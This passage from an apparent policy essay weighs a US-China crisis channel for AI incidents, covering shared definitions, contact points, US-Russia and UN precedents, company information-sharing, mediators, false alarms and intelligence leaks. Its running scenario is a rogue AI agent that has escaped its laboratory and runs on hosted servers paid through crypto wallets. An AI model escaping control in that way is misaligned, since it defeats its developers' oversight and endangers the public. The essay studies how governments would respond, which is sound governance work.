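- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
- routinely sharing information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules
- establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

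A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, companies, and civilian and military cybersecurity specialists. This design addresses several credibility problems. Shared definitions would give a severity level the same meaning for both governments, routine exchanges would build a record, and reviews would let each side check whether the other's past warnings were accurate.

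It is less clear who should answer the line. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests American companies' models, with China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator on the other side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American offices with some role in governing advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for working with other countries to reduce risk. It describes a similar problem in China. Xiao, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre CISS, adds that companies and universities have most of the expertise while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. She suggests starting with emergency contact points at the relevant agencies. This is probably the most practical first step because it doesn't require a new institution, though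 the duty officers on each side would still need permission to act on what they heard.

Chinese scholars also want a say in the rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports incident reporting and early warning but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US", according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also worries that AI security could become an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange. A severity scale written only by the US would confirm her fears, especially if American officials first used it to report an agent running on a Chinese model. The Center for American Progress recommends an "AI red phone" and a joint definition of a genuine security threat, which would start narrow and expand later. It also suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts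 on the Hugging Face hack and take questions. That would start building a record and reveal little new information, since much of the story is already public.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, polled seven former US officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety. He asked how likely US-China talks on each of twelve topics were to be productive. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance: nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The sample was tiny and came largely from Kimmel's contacts. But the result is mildly encouraging for a purely technical channel, because fixing shared software is fairly similar to exchanging traces of a rogue AI.

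### Routes outside the leaders' offices

The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three channels that the United States and Russia agreed to set up in 2013. Their computer emergency teams, which help organisations respond to cyberattacks, would exchange traces of malicious software that seemed to come from each other's territory. Officials could make formal inquiries about serious incidents through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and a direct voice line would connect senior security officials in a crisis. The United States and China could divide the work the same way, with engineers handling wallet addresses and leaders talking only if an incident began to look like an attack.

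More than 120 countries have joined the United Nations' directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, according to UNIDIR's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory*. *Confidence-building measures* (Dominioni, 2026) says that UN staff test the directory by emailing the contacts and asking them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. The UN has also run a simulation exercise and circulated a sample template for messages. The directory would be a useful backup, but the 24 hours allowed for confirming receipt is longer than the whole 18-hour timetable for sending an AI warning. Some governments also objected to using the directory to pass political judgement on other states, which is another reason to leave blame out of a first message.

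Companies could warn each other faster than governments could. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by four American AI companies, share information about flaws in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting and Incident Response* (2026) distinguishes this voluntary sharing from formal reports to a government. Before the September talks, Washington suggested that American and Chinese laboratories could police themselves and share information to prevent AI cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress thinks self-policing is too weak for incidents this serious. A laboratory may also hesitate to tell a foreign competitor that its agent has escaped. Hosting companies in Ohio and Guizhou have less to hide, and they could exchange wallet addresses without revealing anything about either country's models.

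Scientists at government testing bodies such as CAISI could agree on how to test a captured agent, so that each country could repeat the other's results. This would probably take too long to help in the first hours, but it could settle a later argument about how dangerous the agent was.

A third country could help when each government wants to share a piece of information only if the other already has it. Farrell and Rabin note that a mediator can collect information from both sides and reveal only part of it. Suppose Washington gave Singapore a list of thirty suspicious wallets and Beijing gave it a list of forty. If three wallets appeared on both lists, Singapore could tell both governments about those three and keep the rest secret. Both would have to trust Singapore to protect the lists, although cryptographic methods can find such matches without a mediator. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*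 (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker more honest. If Washington sent the same warning to Beijing and Singapore, lying would damage its reputation with both. But an embarrassed government might be less willing to admit an escape to two countries than to one.

Unofficial talks are more useful for preparation. By 2024, experts from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS had been meeting in neutral countries for five years, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They began a glossary of military AI terms that compares the two governments' published definitions without merging them. A similar glossary for AI incidents could prevent an argument during an incident over what "loss of control" means.

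### False alarms, leaks and false reassurance

Sceptics can fairly object that if warnings are easy to send, many will be wrong. Xiao cautions that the other side could mistake an erroneous warning for deliberate hostility. Frequent errors would be tolerable if each led only to a search. With the earlier numbers, if one warning in ten is right, ten searches cost 10 units and prevent 20 units of harm. But ten unnecessary data centre shutdowns would be a disaster. The sender should promptly withdraw a mistaken warning and explain the error, because its record would suffer more if the recipient discovered the mistake first.

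Intelligence leakage is harder to prevent. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) model a spy who avoids acting on information to appear ignorant, so that the target keeps acting openly. Even a very short warning could end that advantage. Washington could wait until it found the same wallet through an ordinary source, such as the company in Ohio, or ask that company to contact Guizhou directly. If neither was possible, officials would have to choose between protecting a secret source and sending the warning.

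The line could also make people feel safer without working. Kimmel acknowledges that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as looking responsible or adding an achievement to a summit statement. American officials might then spend less on finding rogue agents at home because they expected a Chinese warning that never came. Regular tests would expose the problem, particularly if the governments published how long each reply took. If Beijing had left the last three tests unanswered, American cloud companies would know not to count on its help.
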